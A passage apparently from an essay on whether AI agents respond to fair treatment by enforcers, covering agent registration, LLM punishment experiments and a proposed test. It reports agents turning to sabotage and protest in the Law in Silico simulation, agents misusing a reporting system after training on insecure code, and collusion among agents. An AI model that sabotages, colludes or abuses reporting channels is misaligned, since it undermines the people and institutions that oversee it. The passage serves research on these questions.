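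One reason to focus on people is legal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI agent to an identifiable person or organisation, because current technical standards can establish what an agent is permitted to do but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If people or companies bear the consequences, they are the ones who need the reasons for a penalty and a way to contest it.

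Perceived legitimacy is also a belief, and nobody has shown that today's agents hold beliefs of that kind. Fines reduced collusion without any mention of fairness, and agents without memory cannot build up trust or resentment over several decisions. On this view, an enforcer needs appeals from agents only when they help correct mistakes, and should judge those appeals by their accuracy.

### Whether agents respond to how they are treated

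The opposing argument is that language models learn from human writing, in which people often resent unfair treatment and cooperate with authorities they respect. A model trained on this writing may behave similarly even if it feels nothing.

Some experiments show that models react to unfairness between others. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), five models watched one player divide $30 with another. Each model could accept the division and keep $10, or give up part of it to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several models paid to punish unfair divisions, though Qwen-2.5 rarely did. *Outraged AI* (2025) used a similar task and reports that the models' self-rated emotions influenced their choices more than cost did.

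This is evidence that some models reproduce a human response to unfair outcomes. But the models were bystanders, the money was imaginary, and the unfairness was in how the money was divided, not in the procedure. A model that punishes a selfish player might still respond the same way whether or not it gets a hearing itself.

The workers in *Law in Silico* seem more relevant, because they were subject to the courts' decisions. When the courts were corrupt, the workers sued less and turned to protest and sabotage. But suing had become less useful, so a purely self-interested worker would have had reason to do the same. The researchers also gave the workers personalities, which the models may have been acting out.

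Ye and Steinhardt found that training agents on unrelated bad advice and insecure code was enough to make them misuse a reporting system, before anyone had treated them unfairly. Differences in how agents respond to authority may therefore come mostly from their training. The effects could also change with newer models, since most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best now available.

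A better test would keep the penalties and the chance of reversal the same for all agents. Some penalised agents could receive reasons, some a hearing that cannot change the result, some both and some neither. All of them would need to remember what had happened. If the hearing alone made agents break fewer rules later, incentives could not easily explain it. The 1990 experiment with students used the same logic when it let some of them speak only after the decision. But the students could also rate how fair the procedure was, and it's much less clear what an agent's rating would mean.
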